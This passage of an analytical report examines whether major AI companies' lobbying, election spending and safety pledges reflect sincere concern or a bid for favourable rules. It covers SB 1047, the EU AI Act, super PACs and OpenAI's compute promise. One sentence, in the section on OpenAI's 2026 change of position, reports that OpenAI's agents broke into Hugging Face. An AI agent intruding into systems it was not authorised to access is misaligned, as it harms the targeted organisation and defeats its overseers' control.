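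| Microsoft | Sought lighter duties for model developers (lobbying), later signed the Code | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

A company whose position is "unclear" may still oppose a bill through a trade association, without signing anything itself. Chamber of Progress, a lobbying group whose backers included Google and Meta, opposed SB 1047.

OpenAI's lobbying on the EU AI Act is the best-known case of a company asking for one thing in public and another in private. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, TIME published European Commission documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied for lighter rules in Europe. In a September 2022 paper, the company had argued that officials should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high risk" in themselves, a label that carries heavy duties under the Act. The version the European Parliament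 approved in June 2023 did not treat them that way, although it added other duties for their developers.

The contradiction is less sharp than it looks, because OpenAI could have changed its position in the eight months between the paper and Altman's testimony, when ChatGPT was released. But Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, a remark he soon withdrew.

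According to TIME, Google and Microsoft had also wanted the heaviest duties to fall on businesses that used a model in risky ways, not on its developer. That would have moved costs from some of the world's largest companies to their customers, many of them much smaller. The companies sought favourable rules by playing down the risks of their models, the reverse of what Andreessen and Ng accused them of.

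### SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 is the best test of whether large companies resist rules that apply mainly to them. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut a model down. It would have applied mostly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, which few start-ups could have afforded.

OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. Google and Meta also wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to raise concerns. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. One of his reasons was that it covered models based on their cost and size, and so could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous.

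Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, writes that Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, but the company's letters were more ambivalent. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators changed it, in particular so that the state would hold companies responsible after a catastrophe but have less power to enforce safety standards beforehand. Legislators made some of the changes, and in August Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, although it wasn't certain. A critic can fairly say that Anthropic helped weaken the bill, but it then gave the weaker version more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta did.

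These letters count against the claim that large developers want strict rules to burden small ones, since most of the companies opposed a strict rule that exempted small developers. The letters fit the claim about avoiding stricter law better, although some objections may have been honest.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

By March 2025 the leading companies had mostly stopped asking for regulation and were talking about growth and competition with China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). That month OpenAI proposed regulatory relief in return for working with the US government, according to Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026). This roughly fits the prediction about falling effort, since President Trump had just revoked Biden's order, new federal rules were unlikely, and the warnings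 became rarer.

OpenAI then reversed itself. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on what a model can do, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. The company wanted common testing standards, independent assessment, security requirements and incident reporting. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also wanted evaluations that a model would have to pass before release.

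Critics close to the White House replied that companies were lobbying for rules that would protect their dominance. But NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reports that OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only the few companies building the most powerful models, and did not want them used against open models. A company hoping to burden its smaller rivals would be unlikely to ask for those limits. However, a rule based on capability could apply to small developers later, once powerful models become cheap to train.

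OpenAI also endorsed four California bills that day, some of which it had previously lobbied against. The endorsements are weaker evidence of a change of heart than they seem:

- SB 813 has the state set criteria for organisations that can evaluate AI risks. It doesn't by itself oblige a developer to hire one, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026).
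- AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, whose use becomes compulsory for the audits it covers in 2029.
- AB 1864 requires companies that make synthetic DNA to screen for dangerous sequences. The burden falls on them and not on OpenAI.
- SB 1119 requires risk assessments and independent child-safety audits from operators of companion chatbots. Of the four, this is the one most likely to cost OpenAI something.

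The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day of the announcement. OpenAI's support therefore came too late to help either bill pass.

OpenAI said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. That may well be true, since its agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. The break-in also made regulation more likely, and a company that expects a law has a reason to help write it. OpenAI urged Congress to act before it adjourned in December, which would have settled the rules before newly elected members took their seats. It did not name a bill, so it was not committed to a particular text.

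On 4 November, the day after the midterms, Lehane went further and called for enforceable standards and ways to shut down dangerous systems. Jolyen (2026), in *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*, reports that Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute doubted this because OpenAI had opposed safety rules in the past. She has a point, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI also asked for lighter federal rules in 2025, when Washington was willing to grant them, which weakens any reply that it always wanted such rules to be federal.

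### What lobbying reports reveal

US companies must report every quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia all spent record amounts in the third quarter of 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. According to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Meta spent $5.9 million, more than any other big technology company.

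Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that the three record-setting companies together spent 61% more on lobbying than in the same quarter of 2025. It gives a total of $7.5 million for the quarter, while the companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods.

The companies' federal lobbying totals are tiny beside their revenue. Based on the quarterly revenues in *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic spent about $1 on federal lobbying for every $8,000 of revenue, and OpenAI about $1 for every $6,500. Lobbying can still matter at this scale, and the totals leave out other kinds of influence, such as setting the agenda through a published safety framework.

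The reports also reveal little about what a company wanted because, as Exame points out, listing a subject doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed a measure. For example, OpenAI's report lists antitrust protection for sharing information between competitors, although Lehane had said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to discuss safety. OpenAI may have wanted more protection than it admitted, or it may have been explaining to officials why it didn't need any. The report also lists copyright, cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and frameworks for safety oversight. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026) lists Anthropic's subjects, which include child safety, export controls and the electricity costs of data centres. Many of these subjects have nothing to do with whether models are safe.

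### Election money on both sides

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterms. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter safeguards | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws |
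| Main backers | Anthropic and its chief executive, with other supporters of AI safety | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled when the count appeared |

The spending totals and results come from a syndicated report on NDTV Profit, which got Public First's total from the group itself. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a narrower count, by the tracker Tech Influence Watch, of $79 million in AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats.

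Leading the Future's higher success rate means little, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Committees linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican in a close Senate race in South Carolina, and she lost. Money spent on safe seats can still buy access, which is more useful for blocking a law than for passing one, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. But some of the winners favour regulation. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

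The fiercest contest was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and ran in June's Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, slightly less than the roughly $23 million these figures add up to.

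Leading the Future may have wanted to make an example of Bores. Sledge describes AI super PACs copying the crypto industry's method of building a large fund and using it to punish candidates who want regulation. If so, the plan partly backfired. Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected, and both networks spent much less on contested races in the autumn. It is also hard to attribute Bores's defeat to money, since his side had nearly twice as much from these two networks as the other side did.

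The split into two camps weakens the claim that safety is the industry's joint plan to win protective rules. If strict rules shielded OpenAI from start-ups, its president, Brockman, would have had a financial reason to fund Public First, but he funded the side that wanted to override state safety laws. OpenAI said in its policy agenda that it supported states in aligning around SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so its position differed somewhat from that of the side its president funded. Brockman gave the money as an individual, but legislators could hardly ignore his role at OpenAI.

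The phrase "backed by Anthropic" simplifies where the money came from and how it could be used. Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to Public First's super PACs. The company gave millions of dollars to a non-profit associated with the network and, according to Sledge, barred the non-profit from spending that money on elections. This condition has a limited effect, because a group that receives money for policy education can spend more of its other funds on campaigns.

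Commercial advantage is a weak explanation for Public First. Laws such as SB 53 may give Anthropic an advantage over less careful rivals of its own size, but that advantage is small compared with the risks of fighting a sitting president. Anthropic told investors that its positions could lead to investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff, according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had already lost its military business over a related dispute.

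Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety non-profit, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The totals for the two networks contradict this, though it is closer to the truth for personal donations. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in the election cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Those donors may have cared about taxes or other issues besides AI.

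### OpenAI's promise of computing power

No known audited figure shows what any of these five companies spends on safety. The most specific public commitment of resources came from OpenAI on 5 July 2023, about two weeks before the White House commitments. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems much smarter than people. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do the work.

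As worded, the pledge was smaller than most readers probably assumed. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team would get 20 units over four years, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company used 1,000 units in the fourth year, the team would get 0.5% of that year's total.

Even so, the team apparently didn't get the computing power it was promised. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never came close to the promised amount. Leike resigned that month and wrote publicly that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team. That August Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company.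 This wording lets OpenAI decide what counts as safety work. It might include training a model to refuse harmful requests, for instance, which OpenAI would do for its customers anyway.

The unnamed sources may have had grievances, and OpenAI has never published the usage records that could settle the matter. But Leike led the team and made his complaint under his own name. The episode is the best evidence for the prediction that safety spending favours what outsiders can see. OpenAI got credit the day it announced the commitment, and nobody outside could check whether the team received the chips. A partly innocent explanation is that ChatGPT had made computing power scarce throughout the company, but a promise to reserve computing power is only useful when it is scarce.

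### Safety resources beside lobbying totals

The other disclosures are patchy. The first-half lobbying figures in the table come from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | What outsiders know about safety resources |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.22 million in the first half, $1.53 million in the third quarter | About 30 people on the safety of very advanced AI, down to about 16 by August 2024, by a former researcher's estimate |
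| Anthropic | $3.53 million in the first half, $2.11 million in the third quarter | $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, a total that doesn't separate out safety |
| Google | About $6.5 million in the first half | DeepMind's main safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and 37% in the first part of 2024, by its own account |
| Meta | $5.9 million in the third quarter | About 40,000 people on "safety and security" in early 2024, mostly for its social networks |
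| Microsoft | About $5 million in the first half | More than 400 people on responsible AI at the end of 2023, over half of them full time |

The figures in the last column all measure different things. Meta's 40,000 people include moderators who remove abusive posts, and Microsoft's 400 include people who work on fairness and privacy. The Indian Express gives Anthropic's computing bill, but a company can use the same chips to train a more capable model and to test it for dangerous abilities. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has also committed $200 million to work on the economic effects of AI, but this isn't spending on making models safer.

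If a small team of 30 safety researchers costs $1 million per person a year in pay and computing, which is probably low for a frontier company, the total is $30 million. That is roughly six times what OpenAI spends on federal lobbying at its 2026 rate, about $5 million a year. A company that cared only about favourable rules could hire many more lobbyists with that money, so political influence is unlikely to be the main purpose of the research. It may be the main purpose of some cheaper, more visible measures.

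The comparison leaves out state-level and European lobbying, trade associations, advertising and executives' donations. The Brockmans' $50 million alone is about ten times what OpenAI spends on federal lobbying in a year. If that money counts as OpenAI's political spending, the result of the comparison is reversed.

### How well the charge fits each company

Meta fits the charge worst, at least as Ng and Sacks made it, because it has openly opposed regulation rather than exaggerating the dangers of AI to win strict rules. It spends heavily on lobbying, refused to sign the EU's Code, and in 2025 set up its own super PACs to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its safety framework, published a week before the Seoul deadline, could be an attempt to avoid stricter law, but there is little evidence about whether Meta is sincerely concerned about safety.

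Google's record fits a modest version of the claim that companies adopt safety measures to avoid regulation. It tried to shift duties away from developers in Europe and wrote against SB 1047, but its lobbying spending has hardly changed. DeepMind also had a safety framework before the Seoul summit and a growing safety team, which suggests that some people there have their own reasons for doing safety work.

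There is too little evidence for a confident judgement about Microsoft. In May 2023 it proposed licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that run them. Microsoft owns many data centres, so this is one of the better examples of a rule that could have protected a large company. It doesn't appear to have pushed hard for the idea since, and its lobbying in Europe favoured lighter duties for developers.

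OpenAI's conduct up to the summer of 2026 fits the claim about avoiding stricter law fairly well. It sought lighter duties in Europe, opposed SB 1047, asked for relief when Washington was offering it, and apparently failed to deliver computing power it had publicly promised. Its conduct doesn't fit the claim about burdening rivals well, apart from Altman's call for licences in 2023. OpenAI changed its position in September 2026 after frightening evidence from its own systems, so the change is probably at least partly sincere. A better test would be whether OpenAI supports a costly bill before it passes, and SB 1119 is the closest it has come so far.

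Anthropic's record fits sincere concern better than the other companies' records do, though it also fits the claim about gaining influence. It supported SB 53 before it passed, and it told investors in its prospectus that rules it favours could slow its growth relative to competitors. Lawyers list anything that might go wrong in a prospectus's risk section, so that statement alone proves little, but it matches what the company did. Lansing cites a Politico report that Anthropic was quietly offering lawmakers a bill of its own, under which the government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. A company trying only to avoid regulation wouldn't give the government that power, even with a threshold so high that officials would rarely use it. But Lansing is right that Anthropic likes to write the rules itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its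 S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.
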